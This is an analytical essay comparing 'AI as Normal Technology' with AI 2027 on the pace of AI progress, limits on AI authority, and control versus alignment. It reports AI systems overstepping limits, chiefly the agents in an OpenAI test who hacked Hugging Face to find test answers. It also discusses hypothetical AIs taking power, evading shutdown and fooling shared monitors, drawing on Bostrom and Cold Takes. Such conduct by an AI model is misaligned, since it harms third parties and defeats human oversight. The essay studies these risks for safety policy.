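Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as a historical example. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took two decades to go through a comparable cycle of practice and improvement because developers couldn't let them crash repeatedly to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

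The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. While hospitals were deliberating over sepsis tools, doctors were already using ChatGPT, and 76% of those in one study had used it for clinical decisions. The paper also questions the "speed limits" on learning from the real world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, while self-driving cars took two decades because their software learned much less from each mile than a person does. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why that should stay true.

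The driving example shows that no law of nature makes learning slow, but not that AI will soon learn as efficiently as a teenager. Even if it did, regulators would still want to see a safety record. The reply about adoption is stronger, but mostly for AI companies. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion gives it very little authority, while an AI company that puts thousands of agents to work on its next model gives them a lot and doesn't need approval from a hospital committee or grid regulator.

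The disagreement about speed is mainly about deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the pace of progress in methods does not directly affect AI's impact, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. The AI Futures Project thinks the most important deployment will happen inside AI companies, where the usual delays hardly apply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement in methods is possible, but expect automation to increase gradually, with no single decisive moment. The AI Futures Project also expects no such moment, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

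### Task lengths in 2026

The most widely used measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and finds the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model fails half the time. This length is the model's *time horizon*. METR (2026) found that the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At the older rate, the time horizon grows a little over threefold in a year, compared with tenfold at the newer rate. Public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

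The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong.

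A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most have answers that a computer can check, as do the tasks on which companies can most easily train models by reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR gave models tasks requiring judgment, the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly found that the three measures on which progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

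Company records point the same way. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That would put their time horizon on real work at around three hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on running models efficiently.

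Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such in-house figures with forecasts. He looks at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual one, and calculates that extrapolations of METR's trend overstate it 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. If the gap stayed constant, it would matter less than its size suggests, because at a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means AI would reach forecast levels about 18 months late. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but the growth of in-house figures is the right place to look for evidence against a fast takeoff.

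### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Task lengths show what AI can do, but the self-improvement model also depends on how much those abilities speed up research. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. As the head of Anthropic, he has reasons to describe its technology as powerful, so it helps that outsiders have examined the company's records.

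Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises eleven weeks of work by METR's staff at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With much less confidence, METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

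The figure is uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast, and other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) is convinced that the acceleration is real, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Only the unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. METR also discloses, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment and chose its own conclusions, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence.

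AI could write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. Suppose coding takes up 30% of the time in a research project, and running experiments and deciding what to try next take up the rest. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would still take 70% as long as before, so research could go at most about 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but that the company did not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many other bottlenecks.

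So far AI is taking over the parts of research where success is easy to check, while people still supply most of the judgment about what is worth trying. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, working under human direction. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. No company has one, so the model with R equal to A does not describe any current company.

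In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the Anthropic findings lead him to expect AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he used to, because it is already better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. He has changed his mind less about whether an explosion would follow. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute is evidence against the strongest bottleneck theories, which predicted that extra research labour would make little difference. But a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, which he always thought was the more plausible version of the bottleneck theory. He regards the question as open, but says full automation would make progress two or three times faster even without an explosion, which he thinks is already more than people can handle.

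If that is right, there is reason to worry about speed even if l/b is not above 1. At METR's current rate, by the time a power company finished a year-long trial of an agent, there would be models with ten times the time horizon. People who monitor AI for danger have the same problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, a little over 3.6 months after 15 July.

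## Why do others say authority matters more than intelligence?

People who would rather limit AI's authority think an AI's intelligence is only loosely linked to how dangerous it is. The speed of AI progress therefore matters less to them than to people who expect smarter AI to be more dangerous.

Dennett warned against giving "basically clueless machines" too much authority. He thought people would do this through steps that each made good sense. For example, people use calculators for long sums instead of working them out on paper, and a doctor who overrules a diagnostic program with a better record than any human's risks a malpractice suit.

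Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people kept their own skills and did not fool themselves about what the machines understood, but he expected both to be hard. Since Weizenbaum's ELIZA, people have credited programs with more understanding than the programs have, which tempts people to ask too much of a program and then trust the result. In NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, the philosopher Alva Noë addresses the loss of skills by responding to Dennett's remark that losing the electricity grid would throw society back into the 19th century. Noë thinks it would be worse than that, because people would lack the know-how their ancestors had.

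Dennett was writing about programs like IBM's Watson, and "clueless" is a poor description of the agents of 2026. But his argument applies whenever people trust a system to do more than it can do reliably. The gap between trust and reliability can grow even as systems improve, if trust grows faster.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied the same idea to language models in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023). He worried about mediocre AI that is unreliable, widely used and connected to more and more other software. In his view, power matters most and is usually a matter of access, since even a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

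### Harm from an obedient AI

Limits on authority protect against a kind of harm that alignment does not, because an AI can pursue exactly what people intend and still be wrong. Suppose the power company's agent is perfectly aligned and aims only to keep the lights on without damaging equipment. But a clerk has mistyped a transformer's safe limit in the agent's records, entering 150 megawatts instead of 105. On a hot afternoon, demand climbs and the agent looks for spare capacity.

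If the agent has wide permissions, it can operate every breaker in the region without asking anyone. It can also adjust the protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current gets too high. The agent sends 140 megawatts through the transformer. The relay would have cut the flow at 126, but the agent has already reset it to match the figure in the table. The transformer burns out, and the company may wait a year or more for a new one.

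With narrow permissions, the agent can move at most ten megawatts at a time, must wait for a temperature reading after each move, and cannot touch the relays. It raises the transformer's load from 95 megawatts to 105 and then to 115. A temperature alarm goes off, and the agent has to undo its last move and call an operator. If the thermometer is broken too, the relay disconnects the transformer at 126 megawatts and a suburb loses power for an hour.

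The company's average yearly loss is the number of errors per year times the cost of each. A more capable agent mainly reduces the number of errors, while narrower permissions mainly reduce the cost of each error. Suppose an error costs $20 million with wide permissions and $50,000 with narrow ones. An excellent agent that has wide permissions and errs once in ten years costs the company an average of $2 million a year. A poor agent that has narrow permissions and errs ten times a year costs it $500,000 a year.

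These invented figures leave out the drawbacks of narrow permissions. The company has to pay more operators, and on some afternoons acting ten megawatts at a time will be too slow to prevent a blackout. The calculation also holds only if the limits do, which is safer to assume with an agent that makes mistakes than with one that looks for ways around them.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices that automated high-speed trading probably contributed to. The crash led to new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. A circuit breaker works the same way whether the programs causing a plunge are clever, stupid or malicious.

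### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think comparisons of intelligence are misleading, because human power has never depended on brains alone. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare an AI with people who have AI of their own, and they doubt that the AI would outperform those people by much.

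They grant that chess is an exception, because the machine's speed matters so much that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to it. But they argue that few jobs are like chess, and that where people do need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep people in charge of the whole. They also make two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

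The prediction about persuasion matters a great deal for limiting AI's authority, because operators would be little use as gatekeepers if an agent could talk any of them into handing over a password. Narayanan and Kapoor object that tests of AI persuasion put too little at stake for participants. In one test, the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit of what is possible. Forecasting improved when researchers identified unusually good forecasters, and again when they found better ways to combine forecasts, so anyone who had taken an earlier generation's best as the limit would have been wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never assumed human ability was fixed. They claim that enormous amounts of calculation help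 much less in forecasting than in chess, so trained people with fairly simple tools can forecast nearly as accurately as is possible.

That is plausible for elections, but it may not hold in a control room. An operator who needs AI to check an agent's work relies on the checking AI to catch errors. If the agent and the checking AI run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a separate reason to look beyond the model, which is that an AI often lacks the information to determine whether its work will do harm. In their phishing example, an attacker searches social media for a company's staff, picks a target, has an AI write a persuasive email and then uses the stolen password. Marketing departments also need persuasive emails, and the model has no way to distinguish the two uses. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream of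 the model, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. A power company has the same problem, because a planning engineer and a saboteur may both ask an agent which three substations the region most needs.

A developer could try to solve this by giving the model more information about its users, so that it could judge their intentions. But an attacker could then steal a great deal of private data through the model. Giving the model this access would also break the rule of *least privilege*, under which each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Relying on an AI's good judgment can therefore mean giving it more authority.

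Narayanan and Kapoor expect faulty systems to fail in lesser jobs first, but that depends on people measuring the right thing. An agent that does 99 switching jobs on a power grid perfectly and makes an absurd error on the hundredth is 99% accurate but unfit to run the grid. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

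### Between full autonomy and constant supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor say discussions of control tend to offer two extremes: either the AI makes all the safety decisions while it runs, or a person approves everything it does. They think constant approval usually fails, because the person starts approving things without checking them or a less cautious competitor wins the business. They prefer methods that engineers already use on other machines. Auditors can examine a system before the company uses it and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can bring in a person only when something looks unusual. Designers can make actions reversible and use a simpler, more reliable AI to monitor a more capable but less reliable one.

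Several of these measures saved the transformer. The agent's actions were reversible because they were small, the temperature alarm monitored them, and least privilege denied the agent access to the relay. None of these required anyone to know in advance that the table was wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will do most to push companies towards such methods, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They think regulation should also help. But they leave out military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and needs a separate study. So their essay gives little help with weapons, where many people most want to limit AI's authority.

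*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) divides the range between no autonomy and full autonomy into levels, based on how much the model controls what a program does.

| Level | What the model decides | What it might do for a power company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarise the night's alarms |
| Router | Which of a few fixed paths to follow | Send an alarm to the line crew or the substation crew |
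| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Run a demand forecast for a district it picks |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Run studies until it finds a workable switching plan |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Write its own switching program and run it |

Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risk to people rises with each level of autonomy, because people give up more control. An error in code that an agent writes and runs can spread before anyone has read it, unlike an error in a summary, which misleads one reader. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify the harms they foresaw. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning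 system against another.

The levels measure autonomy well but leave out access. A router that controls a circuit breaker can black out a town, while an agent that writes and runs its own code on a sealed computer can do little outside it. The boundary of the top level is also unclear. Mitchell and her colleagues describe it as agents that can go beyond constraints people set in advance, but many coding agents now write and run code under limits that range from strict to almost none. To apply their rule, a company would have to ask what each agent can access as well as how much it decides.

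### Law instead of values

Hanson, the economist who argued with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, he asked readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose a new one. Most would look for a place where they could make a living and the law protected them from theft and violence, and few would study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thought people should judge future robots the same way. In his view, what robots want matters little as long as they get it by trade and settle disputes with people under a law that both sides accept.

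He thought this would hold even for robots far more capable than people. Humanity would then be like someone choosing a country to retire to, with few skills to sell but some property to live on. If the robots relied on the same law to keep peace among themselves, they would have a reason not to break it by robbing humans.

Hanson therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions outside the AI can provide safety, but he would not keep AI away from power. He wanted capable robots because they make better trading partners. The weakness in his argument is that robots could need a system of law without needing one that protects people. Human societies have often kept orderly property law for some of their members while denying it to others. The right to sue would also do little to help a power company after an agent had destroyed its transformers.

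### Is control without alignment enough?

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is an important part of a safety plan, especially in the early years. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. The project also accepts that such methods might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it does not believe AI will stay that limited.

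The AI Futures Project makes the point with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all threats to computer security into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will probably stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. Organisations that really do face hostile intelligence services also make sure that their own staff are not working for the enemy. The project considers that a form of alignment, and says its own strategy is to avoid having Mossad as an enemy.

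The comparison is apt in one way, because an agent inside a company is more like an employee, who already has some access, than an outside hacker. But it rests on the disputed assumption that the AI outclasses all its guards and their tools. Intelligence agencies also vet their officers but still show them only the files they need, because vetting sometimes fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the critique point by point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they said that control without alignment needed no scientific breakthroughs and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They added that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is true of a regulator's approval or the supply of electrical transformers, but less so of a firewall, which an AI may get through if it becomes better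 at hacking. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later critic, oliviahelens, suspects that the original essay is popular because people wish it were true, and calls technical progress on alignment urgent.

After hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, many AI safety researchers saw a crisis for alignment, while cybersecurity specialists mostly blamed a company that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, side largely with the specialists. They say known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that further spending on control is likely to achieve more than further spending on alignment. But their tone had changed by September 2026, and they now call control "not a solved problem". They want research into better methods, usable tools built from existing methods, and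 changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking.

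The admission about testing weakens their original argument the most. They had hoped to stop the danger at the point where someone decides to give an AI authority, but nobody at Hugging Face had made any such decision about OpenAI's agents.

Kapoor and Narayanan still take some comfort from the incidents, because the agents' misbehaviour soon became public, at a time when the agents were far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This supports their view that problems will be noticed early, though the evidence includes only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capability if companies and governments invest enough. In 2025 they had said there was less need to worry about the speed of AI progress, but speed matters to their side too if control has to keep up.

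Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is right unless some future break occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, that will look for early signs of such a break. In STABL's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.

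The same announcement calls alignment one part of a broad set of defences. It treats resilience, society's ability to cope with whatever gets past the other defences, as central. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, a power company needs protection against models that nobody has aligned, even if its own supplier has aligned its models well.

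### What both camps agree on

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had met for two days that July to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote the article's first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Much of the article refers to *strong AGI*, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply.

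The article makes eleven points. The nine in this table are about forecasts and general policy.

| Both camps agree that | They still differ on |
| --- | --- |
| Until strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology that industries adopt gradually | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier, as the *AI 2027* authors expect |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether anyone can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
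| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How well benchmark scores predict real work; Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outdo AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at tasks as simple as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | How much longer it will take; three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
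| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Developers should disclose their safety measures, auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers need more protection | No difference stated |
| Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing | No difference stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No difference stated |
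| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether AI that does AI research would cause an explosion or stall for lack of real-world data |

Both camps say that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will go on being misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They conclude that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. *AI 2027* adds that this will work only for weaker systems. It expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it treats alignment as essential for strong AGI.

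Both camps also hold that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems. They give nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions as extreme examples. Such a restriction is the central demand of people who want to limit AI's authority, and three of the best-known forecasters of superintelligence have endorsed it. Both camps would advise the power company not to let its agent run the grid alone.

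The Asterisk article does not define "autonomous", so it is unclear whether an agent that may move ten megawatts without asking would count. A footnote adds that the *AI 2027* authors can imagine handing important decisions to AI one day, after someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled, though they say the world is not close to that. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control for as far ahead as they think anyone can usefully plan. So the camp that fears AI more is also more open to eventually giving it authority, because it believes that alignment, if achieved, could make an AI worth trusting.

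## Can an AI gain power that nobody gave it?

The two sides disagree most sharply on this question. If an AI agent that handles a power company's invoices cannot gain access to anything else, denying it control of the circuit breakers limits the harm it can do. If it can gain more access, the grid is safe only if more control would not help the agent achieve its goals, and it would help with almost any long-term goal.

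People *grant* an AI power when those responsible for the system knowingly give it access, and an AI *takes* power when it gets access that those people would have refused. If an engineer types in a password because an agent sent him a forged work order, the agent has taken the access, even though a person let it in. Some cases are mixed. If a company gives an agent an email account for chasing late payers and the agent uses it to hire a contractor for work nobody ordered, the agent has taken the contractor's labour using an account it was granted.

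### Starting from the invoice desk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the classic account of how an AI could go from very little power to a great deal. *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, divides his scenario into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and becomes far more capable. Next it makes a long-term plan in secret, behaving well and escaping human control if it has to. Finally, it carries out the plan in the open.

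Along the way, the AI acquires what Bostrom calls superpowers, such as hacking, manipulating people and making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that good at hacking could almost certainly get into a power company's control network, so the later phases are hard to dispute. The second phase is the doubtful one, because it requires a single AI to outgrow everybody else, including everybody else's AI.

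Yudkowsky and Soares title their chapter on such a conflict "We'd Lose". According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the first of the book's three explicit premises is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how it would do so. They compare the situation to a game against a far stronger chess program, whose victory is much easier to predict than its moves. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while the invoice agent starts with an email account. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the agent could use its intelligence to turn that account into more resources. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on their book's website, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI "a dicey affair". A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including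 whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that people could lose even to AI no cleverer than themselves, because there could be so many copies of it. The essay assumes an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely and that takes far more computing power to train than to run. By the essay's estimate, the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. To avoid being switched off, they could recruit people to rent servers and property on their behalf, or make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work.

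There would be far fewer copies if each needed a lot of computing power for every task, as the best agents now often do. The copies would also have to cooperate with one another against people, which the essay assumes for the sake of argument.

Money may be the easiest thing for an AI to get. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, describes Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that became a millionaire in October 2024 during a cryptocurrency craze. Lazar places the episode somewhere between performance art, alignment research and a pump-and-dump scheme. It shows that an AI can acquire money, but it is weak evidence that an AI could beat the market through skill, and money that a bank can freeze is of limited use to an AI.

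### What stands in the way

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that people will have AI too. The power company's security staff could use it to find flaws before an intruder does, and to watch the network for anything odd. An intruder has to take many steps, and the defenders may need to notice only one of them. Cold Takes answers that a balance of power among many AIs doesn't help people if the AIs side with one another. The AI Futures Project points out that ordinary computer security assumes some tools, such as spam filters, aren't working against the people who use them. This defence therefore needs some alignment, at least in the simpler AI that Narayanan and Kapoor would use as a monitor. That AI must also be able to follow what the more capable one is doing.

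Institutions also make it harder for an AI to gain power. Suppose the invoice agent tried to reach the breakers by having the company hire a contractor who would follow its instructions. The scheme would have to get past the purchasing department, the bank's fraud checks, the licensing board, the security desk at the substation and the engineer on duty. If each of the five would miss it 30% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, it would succeed about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). But if all five relied on the same AI model for their checks, fooling that model would be enough to get past all of them, and the scheme might succeed 30% of the time.

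The AI Futures Project doubts that such checks would hold against a superintelligence. It says ordinary hackers never fully escape the legal order or transform it, but a hostile superintelligence might. It also expects AI companies to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Everyone might then agree to remove some of the checks before any AI had to get around them.

A related hope is that people would see smaller attempts first and act on them. Cold Takes predicts some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid attacking the government until they see a chance to win together. The comparison holds only if nearly all misaligned AIs are patient and good at hiding, which OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were not.

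The most concrete defence is to keep physical systems separate. Engineers call a system *air-gapped* if it has no network connection to the outside. If the breaker controls are air-gapped, an agent in the billing office has no network link through which to send them a command. The company can also install one-way links, which let readings out of the control network but no commands in, and protective relays that engineers can adjust only by hand.

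Separation has limits too, because somebody has to install software updates and carry out repairs, and an AI could try to deceive that person. Cold Takes gives the hypothetical example of a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could not physically act on Earth, but they could pay or threaten people who live here. Separation also makes some systems less useful. A controller cannot respond to the whole region's demand in real time if it is disconnected, so a society cannot isolate everything of value, even if the company can isolate its most dangerous equipment.

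### A small model of the disagreement

A simple formula makes the disagreement exact. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers that go into it:

risk = m × [g + (1 − g) × s]

Here m is the chance that an AI is misaligned, g is the chance that people grant it dangerous authority, and s is the chance that it takes such authority if they do not. The part in square brackets is the chance that the AI ends up with dangerous authority, whether granted or taken. In this formula, a misaligned AI with dangerous authority counts as a catastrophe.

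Suppose m is 0.2 and g is 0.5. Someone who thinks AI could rarely take power might set s at 0.1, while someone who thinks AI could nearly always do so might set s at 0.9.

| Change | Risk if s = 0.1 | Risk if s = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Halve g, by granting less authority | 0.065 | 0.185 |
| Halve m, by improving alignment | 0.055 | 0.095 |
| Halve s, by improving security | 0.105 | 0.145 |
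| Cut g to zero | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Halving m always halves the risk. Halving g reduces the risk nearly as much when s is 0.1, but hardly at all when s is 0.9, because an AI that people refuse to give authority will usually take it anyway. Even a perfectly enforced ban on granting dangerous authority would leave a risk of 0.18 when s is 0.9. With these values of m and g, such a ban reduces the risk more than halving m only if s is below one third.

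The table does not show how hard each change would be to make. A government could forbid utilities to let AI run their grids, but nobody knows how to reliably halve the chance of misalignment. If s is low, it makes sense to start with the ban. If s is high, the best options are improving alignment, making AI less able to take power, or not building the AI yet. The formula does not cover a halt, which would keep an AI with a high s from existing.

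Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers in the formula. The AI Futures Project quotes them as saying that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Unlike nuclear war, they say, catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might establish this. The AI Futures Project replies that the two risks differ only in degree, since two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should quote 0.11 as an estimate. The formula is still useful to someone who distrusts every number in it, because it shows how much the choice between the two approaches depends on s.

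The formula leaves out several important things, including harm from AI that is not misaligned, as when the agent burned out a transformer because of a clerk's typing error. Limits on authority also reduce this kind of harm, so the formula undervalues them.

The formula also treats m, g and s as separate, although they affect one another. A misaligned agent that behaves perfectly during a trial earns trust, so g may be highest for the agents that people should refuse. Granting an agent some authority can make it easier for the agent to take more, which raises s. More capable AI probably also raises s, and it may tempt companies to raise g.

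The formula also omits recovery. If operators could retake the grid within an hour, an AI's brief control of it might be an expensive accident rather than a catastrophe. On the other hand, the formula covers only one AI. If a thousand agents each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking dangerous authority, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

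The best evidence on this question comes from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal tests of hacking ability had attacked outside targets that nobody had assigned. The agents were looking for answers to the test, and their main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already reported that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with the company's public models. Little lasting damage is known.

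Many people took the incident as proof that AI can take authority. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" and says that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described it as the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. In September, Sabin's *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) reported that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

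Others concluded that OpenAI had given its agents too much access. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the agents got out because "someone left the door open", and quotes a security specialist who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that there is no evidence that anyone would have been unable to control the agents. They count 64 days from OpenAI's first sign of trouble, in late May, to the end of the last affected run. During that time, OpenAI restarted its tests after an earlier security breach, only days before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

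OpenAI concedes much of this. It had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products, and its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also says the managers who dealt with the earlier breach did not know how much the agents had already been doing. Nguyen and colleagues make the more serious charge that the company ignored the warnings.

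Both sides have an interest in how people see the incident. Klonick points out that a company looks better if its models are astonishingly capable than if its staff were careless, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to hold OpenAI responsible, which is easier if the agents are ordinary products.

Experts dispute even the word "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the computer security professor Alan Woodward says that the agent did what people had asked it to do, and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do it. Persistently trying to pass a test was enough to lead the agents to take power, even if they had no wish for it.

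The two readings are compatible because they concern different decisions. OpenAI decided how to confine and monitor its agents, and known precautions would probably have stopped them. But Hugging Face had granted the agents nothing, so from its point of view they took all the access they got, and OpenAI's carelessness only gave them the chance. An organisation therefore can't fully protect itself by refusing to give AI authority. A power company that strictly limits its own agent can still be harmed by one that somebody else confined badly. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

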